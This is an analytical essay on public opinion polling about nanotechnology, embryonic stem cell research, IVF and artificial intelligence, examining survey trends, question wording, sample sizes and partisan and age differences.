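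The sample was too small to detect modest changes. Judging by the published statistics, an average would have had to move by about 0.4 to 0.6 points between two surveys to be distinguishable from chance. The largest change in the study, in the benefits people expected for farming and food, was 0.50 points. The researchers also used a test that, in its standard form, treats the four surveys as if different people had answered each one, which loses much of the advantage of surveying the same people repeatedly.

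A large swing in these 34 people's opinions is therefore unlikely, but the panel results can't rule out a gradual one. The 34 also don't represent the whole country. The people who stayed in the panel were richer and better educated than those who dropped out, and probably more interested in technology. Priest and Greenhalgh add that the first interview may have helped people settle their views.

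Two surveys in 2007 put the same questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanotechnology scientists. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) reports that the public worried more about five of the seven possible drawbacks, including lost privacy and lost jobs, while scientists worried more about pollution and new health problems. The scientists' greater concern about these two risks was unusual, since scientists had generally seen less risk than the public in nuclear power and GM food.

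### An experiment with balanced information

The Hart polls showed that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as knowledge spread. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, suspected instead that people who already liked technology were the first to read about it.

Researchers surveyed 1,862 American adults from an online panel in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks, in random order. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where higher scores meant greater benefits relative to risks.

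The researchers also measured two dimensions of people's worldviews. One separates people who accept social ranks ("hierarchs") from those who want more equality ("egalitarians"). The other separates people who put individual freedom first ("individualists") from those who put the community first ("communitarians"). Under their theory, cultural cognition, people judge facts about risk in ways that fit their values. Individualists, for example, tend to play down industrial hazards because admitting them would justify limits on markets.

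Information had no effect on the average score, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it, but it moved the scores of people with different values in different directions.

| Group | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

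Among people given information, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were 0.24 points apart on a scale that spans 3 points. Without information, the gap was 0.08 points in the opposite direction. The change is real but small, and it rests on small groups, since the 350 informed people would make only about 90 per worldview if split evenly. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to confirm a predicted effect.

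Hierarchical communitarians came to see nanotechnology as riskier to the same degree as egalitarian communitarians did, so individualism seems to have mattered more than views about rank. The difference in reactions between hierarchs and egalitarians alone was significant only at the looser 10% level.

Among people who had read only a description of nanotechnology, 81% of those already familiar with it expected more benefits than risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease, pornography and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology can't have caused that. Kahan said that pollsters who credited familiarity for the favorable views had been "confusing cause with effect" (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008)).

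The experiment by Kahan and colleagues shows how opinion might divide if people heard about nanotechnology, but few did. They wrote that polarisation was not inevitable, but expected it could be stronger outside the laboratory, where people choose information that suits them. Priest and Greenhalgh, reviewing the polls up to 2009, found no strong sign of polarisation. In their own panel, members of the environmental group at first saw slightly less benefit than the others, but by the end the groups' ratings were almost identical.

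### Why the backlash did not come

Nanotechnology has had no accident that the public associates with it. Priest and Greenhalgh give this as one reason the public has stayed calm, and note that some of the risks may appear only in the longer term. The absence of an accident helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because support for GM food fell without a disaster.

A better explanation is that the public had no single product to reject. "Nanotechnology" refers to work at the scale of nanometres, and by mid-2010 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had listed more than 1,000 consumer goods that used it. Shoppers who disliked GM food could look for it on a label, but few people would think of sunscreen, trousers and tennis rackets as one technology.

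Attitudes to nanotechnology in food fit this explanation. In the 2007 Hart poll, only 7% of Americans said they would buy food enhanced with nanotechnology, and 62% wanted more information first. Besley describes a Swiss study in which people found a food less attractive when nanotechnology gave it a health benefit than when it was unmodified. People might well have resisted a prominent nanotechnology food, but they did not encounter one. Priest (2009), in *Risk Communication for Nanobiotechnology*, argues that GM organisms have more "cultural resonance" than some other technologies and so attract more public attention.

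Campaigners raised concerns about nanotechnology but did not reach the public. In November 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, pressed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles. Amazon and the retailer Sharper Image then deleted the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products. According to Scheufele and colleagues, the public hardly noticed. British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their food, but the American retailers removed only the word, which gave shoppers less to object to.

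News coverage was rare and mostly about progress, so it did little to spread alarm. Priest and Greenhalgh call nanotechnology an "attenuated" risk, meaning one that institutions and the media play down or ignore. The label fits but does little to explain the lack of alarm. Coverage may have been rare because there was no accident, product or mass campaign to report.

The word may also have become less prominent. IEEE Spectrum suggested that "nano" was turning from the name of a field into "just another prefix". This could explain why no backlash came later, but not why there was none before 2010, when officials were most worried. However, awareness of nanotechnology in food was 5 points higher in the 2025 food survey than in 2022.

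The public consultations were far too small to have calmed a public that had not heard of them. NanoJury UK had 16 members, and the Hart polls recorded almost no change in awareness while the American programmes were running. The consultations may have influenced scientists and officials.

Nanotechnology's lack of a product and a mass campaign probably mattered most, because GM food had both, and neither technology had an accident. This is a judgement based on comparing only two technologies.

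### Reasoning from one earlier technology

People who feared a backlash against nanotechnology based their fears on the most recent controversy, which was over genetically modified (GM) food. The comparison was reasonable, since both technologies were new, invisible to shoppers and promoted by industry. But a single case can't show which of its features caused the trouble. People ate GM food, it reached Europe just after the BSE scandal, and supermarkets could ban it. None of this was true of nanotechnology as a whole.

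A forecaster in 2003 who expected the public to respond to nanotechnology as it had to computers would have predicted broad approval and been closer to the truth. In the 2010 European survey, 77% of respondents were optimistic about computers and information technology. But the forecaster would have been lucky, because nothing known in 2003 showed that computers were the better comparison. Comparing nanotechnology with several earlier technologies would at least have shown how uncertain the outcome was.

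Polls found that people were reluctant about food made with nanotechnology, as the comparison with GM had predicted, but mildly approved of the technology as a whole. Forecasters would have done better to ask which products people would encounter, and whether they could recognise and refuse them, than to ask what nanotechnology as a whole resembled.

Kahan's forecast had a different weakness. It drew on a tested mechanism as well as comparisons with earlier controversies, but the mechanism could work only if many people heard about nanotechnology, and the forecast did not estimate how likely that was.

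Officials prepared for a public that would exaggerate the dangers of nanotechnology, and this mistake may have done harm. In 2007, scientists were more worried than the public about health and pollution. Priest and Greenhalgh fear that, without public pressure, regulators may feel they have no mandate to tighten the rules even as evidence of harm from some nanomaterials accumulates.

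## Embryonic stem cells and IVF

Embryonic stem cells come from human embryos less than two weeks old. They can turn into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hope to use them to treat diabetes, heart disease and spinal cord injuries. Taking the cells destroys the embryo. Most of the embryos come from couples who have had in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place an embryo in the womb. Some of these couples donate the embryos they do not need. Scientists first worked with human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

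Opponents mainly object that an embryo is a human life that nobody may destroy for other people's benefit, not that the research is dangerous. Supporters reply that society has a moral duty to help the sick. Pollsters have therefore mostly asked whether the research is right or wrong rather than how risky it is. But the distinction between morality and risk matters less to the public than to researchers, since people in the European group discussions counted moral worries among a technology's dangers.

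Pew Research Center's *Abortion Viewed in Moral Terms* (2013) shows how much of the objection concerns the embryo. Interviewers asked 4,006 Americans whether each of four practices was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. The party columns include independents who lean towards a party.

| Share saying "morally wrong", 2013 | All | Republicans | Democrats | White evangelicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
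| Abortion | 49% | 64% | 38% | 75% |
| Research with embryonic stem cells | 22% | 30% | 15% | 38% |
| Research with stem cells from other sources | 16% | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| IVF | 12% | 12% | 10% | 14% |

Republicans were twice as likely to object to stem cell research when the cells came from embryos as when they didn't, while the source made no real difference to Democrats. But 16% of Americans objected even to research that used no embryos. Some may have associated stem cells with embryos anyway, and others may distrust medical research in general.

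### Gallup's yearly question

Every May since 2002, Gallup has asked Americans whether they find medical research on embryonic stem cells morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of what they think the law should be. The table gives selected readings from Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*. The last column excludes people who chose neither answer.

| Year | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable, among those who chose |
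|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 52% | 39% | 57% |
| 2004 | 54% | 37% | 59% |
| 2005 | 60% | 33% | 65% |
| 2007 | 64% | 30% | 68% |
| 2009 | 57% | 36% | 61% |
| 2010 | 59% | 32% | 65% |
| 2018 | 66% | 29% | 69% |
| 2020 | 66% | 31% | 68% |
| 2025 | 63% | 29% | 68% |
| 2026 | 59% | 29% | 67% |

Almost all of the lasting change in acceptance came early. Acceptance rose by 10 points between 2004 and 2007, and in the 22 readings since 2005 it has stayed between 57% and 66%, averaging 62%. It peaked at 66% in 2018 and again in 2020.

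In August 2010 a federal judge ruled that the government could not pay for embryonic stem cell research. Gallup's *Americans and Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, a blog post about the ruling, cites a 59% reading as evidence of majority support. Gallup took that reading on 3–6 May 2010, more than three months before the ruling, so it doesn't measure how people reacted to it. The next reading, in May 2011, was 62%, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

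Acceptance of the research, at 59% in May 2026, was the lowest since 2012, but this is weak evidence of a decline. Gallup asked only about 750 people, so the margin of error was 5 points on each reading and about 7 on the change from 2025. The share calling the research wrong did not change, and most of the lost support went to "no opinion", which rose from 5% to 8%. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance fell by nine points among independents. Acceptance of birth control, gambling and divorce also fell among them, so the cause probably had little to do with stem cells.

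Other polls differ from Gallup's on the trend after 2005. Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Americans Favor Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2008) reports on a question that asked people to weigh possible cures against the potential life of embryos. The share choosing cures fell from 57% in July 2005 to 51% in August 2007, while Gallup's figure rose from 60% to 64%. Virginia Commonwealth University's yearly surveys from 2002 to 2010 (there was none in 2009) support Pew's finding. Nisbet and Markowitz (2014) analysed them in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*. After they allowed for differences between the samples, support was highest in 2005 and clearly lower in 2006 and 2007. All three series show a rise before 2005, and the evidence suggests a dip after that rather than further growth.

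The answer options also greatly affect the results. In Pew's 2013 survey, 32% called the research acceptable, 22% called it wrong and 36% said it was not a moral issue. A few weeks later Gallup, which does not offer the third answer, found that 60% called it acceptable and 32% called it wrong. Less than 1% of Gallup's respondents volunteered that it was not a moral issue.

Politicians and campaigners could therefore find a poll for either side. The New Atlantis (2008) describes a 2006 Senate debate in which Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, said that 72% of Americans supported stem cell research. The Catholic bishops, meanwhile, pointed to a poll in which six in ten opposed federal funding for research on embryos. The article criticizes most of these polls for relying on a single yes-or-no question and not exploring what people meant by their answers.

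### How the party gap opened

In May 2026, 75% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans called embryonic stem cell research morally acceptable, according to the Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets*. This 27-point gap did not exist in the same form when the research first became a political issue.

In 2001 President George W. Bush had to decide whether the government should fund embryonic stem cell research. Gallup polls in early August found that support depended on where the embryos came from. For research on discarded embryos, 55% favoured funding and 40% opposed it. Support was 46% for embryos created for research and 28% for cloned embryos. On 9 August Bush announced that the government would fund research only on existing cell lines. Gallup found that 50% approved and 25% disapproved that day, while 60% approved and 34% disapproved over the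 next three days.

The Republican president's decision did not split the parties at once. Republican leaders were divided over funding, with some supporting it and others siding with the religious groups that opposed it. Nisbet and Markowitz cite studies of surveys from 2001, 2002 and 2003 in which party made no statistically significant difference to support for funding after the researchers accounted for religion and other characteristics.

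The 2004 presidential campaign made the parties' positions much clearer. Democratic strategists saw stem cell research as a way to win over moderate Republicans, and their candidate, John Kerry, promised more funding. In a small panel study of 425 registered voters, 43% knew in September that Kerry favoured funding, and 68% knew by mid-October, after a presidential debate. The share who knew that Bush opposed it rose from 58% to 68%. In surveys after the election, party substantially predicted support, even after researchers allowed for religion.

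The panel shows that voters learned where the candidates stood, but not that they changed their minds as a result. Differences by education are further evidence that party cues mattered. Graduates follow politics more closely, and Democratic and Republican graduates were already far apart in 2002. People without degrees began to divide only after the 2004 election, and less sharply. This early gap among graduates is compatible with the finding of no overall party effect before 2004, because graduates made up only 28% of the sample and part of their disagreement reflected religion and ideology.

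In Pew's 2007 survey, 60% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said finding cures mattered more than protecting embryos, a gap of 23 points. Gallup found a 27-point gap in 2026, but it asked a different question, so the two figures don't show that the gap has grown. The gap probably opened mainly between 2004 and 2007 and has lasted since, although campaigning and news coverage faded after 2009, when President Barack Obama lifted Bush's restrictions.

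Average national support rose while the parties moved apart. It jumped between September 2003 and September 2004 in the university surveys, and rose between May 2004 and May 2005 in Gallup's. If both are right, much of the increase came during the 2004 campaign, when voters were hearing a lot about possible cures. From 2004 to 2009, between 52% and 60% of Americans told Gallup they wanted the government to ease or end the limits on funding.

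Nisbet and Markowitz argue that general beliefs about science matter more than party. They sorted people by whether they thought research improves lives and whether they thought it ignores moral values and creates as many problems as it solves. Over the whole period, 74% of "optimists" and 39% of "pessimists" favoured embryonic stem cell research, even though the two groups had similar shares of Republicans. Adding these beliefs to a statistical model improved its predictions about ten times as much as adding party did.

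That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers added party to a model that already included ideology, religion and views on abortion, which overlap with party. People who oppose destroying embryos also have an obvious reason to agree that scientists pay too little attention to moral values, so their opposition may have shaped that belief.

### What the churches contributed

The Catholic Church and some other Christian groups opposed embryonic stem cell research. Some Jewish and liberal Christian groups supported it, and others took no position. Members did not always agree with their church. In Pew's 2007 survey, 59% of white Catholics favoured the research, compared with 51% nationally, but support was 46% among those who went to Mass every week. White evangelical Protestants were the most opposed, with 57% against it overall and 68% against it among weekly churchgoers.

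Weekly churchgoers hear more from their clergy but also tend to be more devout to begin with, so these figures can't separate the effect of the church's message from that of people's own faith. Views on abortion did not fully determine views on embryonic stem cell research either. In 2013, only 36% of Americans who called abortion morally wrong said the same of the research.

### Cells made without embryos

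In November 2007, research teams in Japan and the United States reported that they had turned human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. The method offered a way around the moral objection to using embryos, and people might have concluded that embryo research was no longer necessary.

The polls show little sign of this. The university began interviewing on 26 November 2007, days after the announcement, and found almost the same support as a year earlier. Support was slightly higher in 2008 and higher again in 2010. Gallup's figure fell from 64% in 2007 to 57% in 2009 but recovered to 62% by 2011. The new cells may have made the subject less prominent, though Obama's decision soon afterwards could have had the same effect.

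### Europe in 2005 and 2010

The European Commission's surveys asked about research on cells from embryos less than two weeks old, which scientists would never place in a woman's body. Respondents could approve the research outright, approve it if strict laws applied, approve it only in special circumstances, or reject it altogether.

| Answer | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully approve | 23% | 12% |
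| Approve if strict laws regulate it | 36% | 51% |
| Approve only in special circumstances | 17% | 17% |
| Do not approve at all | 9% | 13% |
| Don't know | 15% | 7% |

Approval rose from 59% to 63% if the first two answers both count as approval. But the share of "don't know" answers halved, and among people with an opinion, approval fell from 69% to 67%. The shift towards wanting regulation was not specific to embryos, since outright approval also fell, and approval under strict laws rose, for gene therapy and for research on stem cells from other sources.

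The averages do not show how much approval changed in individual countries. It rose by at least 8 points in six countries, including Finland, Greece and Ireland, and fell by at least 8 in eight, including Germany, Italy and Poland. The European Commission warned that two surveys are not enough to establish a trend. It also found that the differences between countries did not neatly follow a Catholic-Protestant divide. Nisbet and Markowitz mention research that links low support in Germany, Austria and Poland to the memory of Nazi medicine.

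Many Europeans approved of embryonic stem cell research even though they regarded the embryo as a human being. In 2010, 56% agreed that an embryo is a human being immediately after fertilisation, and 63% approved of the research outright or under strict laws. At least 19% of respondents must have held both views, even if everyone who disagreed with the first statement or had no view on it approved of the research.

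### IVF from 1978 to 2024

IVF also involves the loss of embryos. Cromer explains in *Embryo Personhood's IVF Problem* that American clinics commonly create several, transfer some to the womb and freeze the rest. Couples may later have the spare ones destroyed.

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll of 2,684 Americans taken about ten days later, 93% had heard of the birth (Kiefer 2003, *Gallup Brain*). Gallup asked whether people opposed the procedure because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let infertile couples have a child. Sixty per cent were in favour and 28% against, and 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

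This result undermines the popular story that IVF horrified the public until people got used to it. Newspapers warned of a dystopian future and a spokesman for the Catholic bishops questioned whether science had the right to alter conception, but The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* points out that most Americans did not share this hostility. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* accuses some people of rewriting the history of IVF now that the public opposes cloning and "designer babies". But the poll came after the birth of a healthy baby, so it can't show how people felt about IVF when it was only an idea.

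The best repeated poll question on IVF comes from Australia. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, report fourteen polls in which interviewers asked roughly 1,000 people whether they approved of IVF for married couples who could not have children. Approval was 77% in July 1981, soon after the country's first IVF births. It fell 8 points the following year, which the researchers tentatively link to bad publicity about issues such as discarded embryos. Approval averaged 75% in the polls from July 1982 to January 1997 and 86% in those from 2000 and 2001.

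Australians also became more accepting of some other uses of the technology. Between 1982 and 1993, approval of couples giving spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% to 65%, while disapproval stayed at 30% and the undecided fell from 25% to 5%. In contrast, 30% approved of paid surrogacy in 1993, about the same as the 32% who had accepted surrogacy in general in 1982.

In the United States, Gallup added IVF to its yearly survey of moral attitudes in May 2024. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82% called IVF morally acceptable and 10% wrong. In response to a separate question, 49% called destroying frozen embryos created through IVF acceptable and 43% wrong. Large majorities in both parties accepted IVF, but only Democrats had a majority that accepted destroying the embryos. Gallup did not ask about IVF in its May 2026 survey, so the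 2024 results remain its latest.

The 1978 and 2024 questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but opposition fell from 28% to 10%, too large a drop to come from wording alone. Much of the drop may be due to cohort replacement, since most adults interviewed in 1978 had died by 2024 and younger Americans had grown up with IVF.

### Why babies won more approval than cures

IVF soon provided what its supporters had promised. By 2003 more than a million children worldwide had been born through it, and about 2% of Australian babies were conceived this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that these births helped to raise approval. Embryonic stem cells offered treatments that might come later, and in 2014 Nisbet and Markowitz still called their medical use uncertain. People who know a couple with an IVF child have seen the benefit, but few people have met a patient cured by embryonic stem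 cells.

The births alone cannot explain public support for IVF, because most Americans supported it days after the first one, and 77% of Australians approved when their country had had only a handful. Its purpose seems to have appealed to people from the start. Silber Mohamed (2018), in *Embryonic Politics*, used Pew's 2013 data to test whether the purpose of a procedure changes how religion affects people's judgement of it. Allowing for other characteristics, people who called religion very important were 30 points more likely than those who called it not at all important to consider abortion morally wrong. The difference was 16 points for embryonic stem cell research and 10 for IVF. Silber Mohamed interprets this to mean that devout people judge the loss of embryos less harshly when it leads to a cure, and least harshly when it leads to a child.

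Another possibility is that many people do not know IVF involves the loss of embryos. Silber Mohamed could not test this because the survey did not ask what people knew. Gallup's 2024 results are consistent with it. Acceptance was 33 points lower when the question mentioned destroying embryos, although the blunt word "destroying" may account for some of that difference.

The same Gallup survey suggests that the promise of cures did help stem cell research. In May 2024, 63% accepted research with cells from human embryos, while 49% accepted destroying frozen embryos. Support for the research was still lower than for IVF, which people associate with babies.

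Politics probably widened the difference. After an official ethics report on IVF drew angry letters in 1979, the federal government largely stayed out of IVF, so neither party had much reason to campaign on it. In Pew's 2013 survey, the parties differed by 15 points in the share calling embryonic stem cell research wrong, but by only 2 points for IVF.

That began to change in February 2024, when Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law. Clinics stopped offering IVF until the state passed a law protecting them from prosecution. Center for Genetics and Society's *Most support protecting access to IVF* summarises a poll in which 77% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans wanted to protect access to IVF. Four in ten adults had no view on a ban on destroying the embryos, so opinion on that could still change a lot. AFA Action's *Americans divided on the morality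 of killing frozen embryos created through IVF* reports that the Southern Baptist Convention, a large evangelical denomination, considered a resolution against destroying embryos in IVF in 2024. But many elected Republicans who want legal rights for embryos have said that they support IVF, so Republican voters have had no clear signal to turn against it.

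## Artificial intelligence in American polls

Pollsters have asked Americans about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 1987, when few had any contact with it. They usually describe AI as computers that do things people normally do, such as making decisions or writing text. Most of the questions repeated to track opinion over time are less than six years old, and several began only after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022.

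### One question in 1987, 2015 and 2023

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked whether AI would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of each if computer scientists "really were able to develop" it. Monmouth University Poll repeated the question in *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and again in January 2023 (Monmouth University Poll, 2023).

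| Answer | 1987 | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Equal amounts | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| No answer | about 12% | 4% | 3% |
| More harm, among those who answered | 44% | 44% | 43% |

Between 1987 and 2023, the share expecting more harm hardly changed, while the share expecting more good halved and the share choosing the middle answer grew. It is unclear when this happened, because the first two polls were 28 years apart. People may also have been judging different things, since the question described a machine that did not exist in 1987, but by 2023 almost half of Americans used voice recognition every week.

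Between the 2015 and 2023 Monmouth polls, the share of people who had heard "a lot" about recent developments in AI rose from 12% to 35%. In 2015, 33% of the people who had heard a lot expected more harm than good, compared with 51% of those who had heard nothing. If each group had kept its 2015 views, greater awareness alone would have lowered the share expecting more harm to about 38% and raised the share expecting more good to about 13%, but the actual figures were 41% and 9%. With only 805 respondents in 2023, those gaps could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that people warm to AI as they hear about it. Kahan made a similar point about nanotechnology, which people who already liked technology were the first to read about.

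The tone of news coverage doesn't explain the decline in the number of optimists either. The computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016, and found that coverage of AI grew sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had become more common. One newspaper doesn't represent everything people read and watched.

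People who expected harm from AI did not necessarily oppose it. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% said AI and robots needed careful management.

Americans' answers to one Monmouth question did change between 2015 and 2023. The share who were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. The margin of error on the change is about 6.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2023, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35.

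### The jump of 2023

The best regular series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

| Interviews | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
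| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points in under five years, and 14 of those points came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and summer 2023. The question's wording did not change during those months. The 2021 question was worded differently, with a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the 2021 and 2022 results are almost the same. All changes since summer 2023 are small enough to be chance.

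The December 2022 interviews took place about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, before most people could have formed a view of it. Over the next few months, the chatbot spread and well-known technologists, including Elon Musk, publicly called for a pause in AI development. The survey can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. Direct experience is unlikely to have caused most of the 14-point rise in concern. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so nearly four in five users would have had to become more concerned to produce the rise on their own.

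The rise in concern about AI has lasted, with concern as high in June 2026 as three years earlier. By contrast, within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, support for nuclear plants had recovered a little under half of its loss.

### Polls that moved differently

Three other series differ from Pew's. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey programme run with Bentley University, reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports whether respondents think AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) reports whether voters think "AI programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. The table shows the negative answers to each question.

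| Year | Pew: more concerned | Gallup: more harm | Napolitan: bad for America | Quinnipiac: more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 34% (June) | |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 28% (July), 40% (December) | 44% (April) |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

The polls are more consistent with one another than they look separately, when opinion appears to have been stable, to have improved and then worsened again, or to have collapsed within a year. Gallup and Napolitan both found that negative views of AI eased between 2023 and 2025, then returned to about their old level or higher. Quinnipiac first asked its question in spring 2025, close to the low point of the other two series, so its 11-point rise probably measures only the second half of the same movement. Pew's figures dipped by 2 points and came back, which could be a smaller version of the same pattern or no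 real change.

The results differ in size partly because Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, while Pew asks how they feel about its growing use. People who found chatbots useful in 2024 may have decided that AI was doing less harm than they had feared but still felt uneasy about its future. No pollster has tested this by asking the same people both questions over time.

Some of the rise in Quinnipiac's polls came from a drop in "don't know" answers, from 18% in April 2025 to 11% in March 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%, compared with 11 points among all respondents.

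Napolitan's headline figure is a net score, the share saying "good" minus the share saying "bad". It rose from +1 in June 2023 to +20 in July 2025, then fell back to +1 that December. A net score exaggerates movement because someone who switches from "good" to "bad" counts twice. The 19-point fall combined a 7-point drop in "good" with a 12-point rise in "bad". The question also names ChatGPT, which encourages people to think of a useful product and may explain why Napolitan's respondents were the least negative of the four groups.

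The Napolitan sample is weaker too. The pollster questioned registered voters online and used quotas to make them resemble the electorate, without choosing them at random. Roser (2026) included only polls with random samples in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of recent polls. To show why, Roser cites an online poll that anyone could sign up for, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

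Even random recruitment leaves out most of the people sampled. In the June 2026 survey, 86% of the panel members Pew invited took part, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, which also accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. If the missing 97% think differently about AI, that could add to the gap between Pew's results and another pollster's, though it would have little effect on Pew's own trend.

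### What the middle option does

Roser compared five polls and found more negative than positive views in each. The balance varies a great deal, though, and much of the variation comes from differences in the answer options. The next table covers six questions from 2026, including one from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and one from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a poll by the research company Ipsos.

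| Poll | Subject of the question | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Impact on the country in ten years | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Pew, February | Impact on society in twenty years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | not offered | 34% |
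| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

When poll questions offer a middle option, positive answers average about 13% and negative ones about 43%. When they don't, the averages are 38% and 55%. The positive average is higher by about twice as much as the negative one, which suggests that many people in the middle lean towards AI when they have to choose. This inference is rough because the questions also differ in other ways.

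It is accurate to say that 9% of Americans are positive about AI if only enthusiasts are counted, or 42% if the count includes everyone who would choose the positive side when pushed.

Pew's two questions show that wording matters even when the pollster stays the same. In February, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society, and in June, 52% felt more concerned than excited about it. The February question asked for a prediction and let people answer "not sure", which 13% did. Opinion may also have worsened a little between the polls.

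Polls that ask people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement hide those who feel both. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Eighty per cent were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Many people hold similarly mixed views of nuclear power.

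People also judge particular uses differently from AI as a whole. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, more than three times the share who expected a positive impact on the country. In the 2023 Monmouth poll, 75% liked the idea of machines doing risky jobs such as coal mining, but only about a third liked the idea of robotic nurses giving medicine. Europeans similarly welcomed medical biotechnology but rejected GM food. Support for AI in medicine has limits, however. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

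### Adults under 30

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has held steady in Pew's polls, but it has moved in opposite directions among younger and older adults. The table combines these figures, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), with Gallup's figures for the youngest group.

| Year | Pew, 18–29 | Pew, 30–49 | Pew, 50–64 | Pew, 65+ | Gallup, 18–29: more harm |
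|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 30% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 36% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 47% |

Every age group became more concerned in 2023. After that, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The gap between the youngest and the oldest shrank from 20 points in 2024 to 4 in 2026. Figures for a single age group are less precise than national ones, but the change built up over several surveys. Gallup's series, which uses a different question and different respondents, also shows the same rise among the young.

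Cohort replacement explains very little of this change. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey. If everyone else in the group had kept their 2023 views, about 94% of these newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to raise the group's average to 55%, so many young adults must have changed their minds. Among those aged 50 to 64, the people who entered the group by turning 50 were less worried than those who left it by turning 65, but that would have lowered the figure by only about 2 points.

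Whether young adults are now the most negative about AI depends on the question. In the ABC News poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Pew's February survey, 48% of people under 30 and 37% of those aged 50 and over expected it to have a negative impact on society. But 35% of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). Young adults seem more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on society, but they don't seem more concerned overall.

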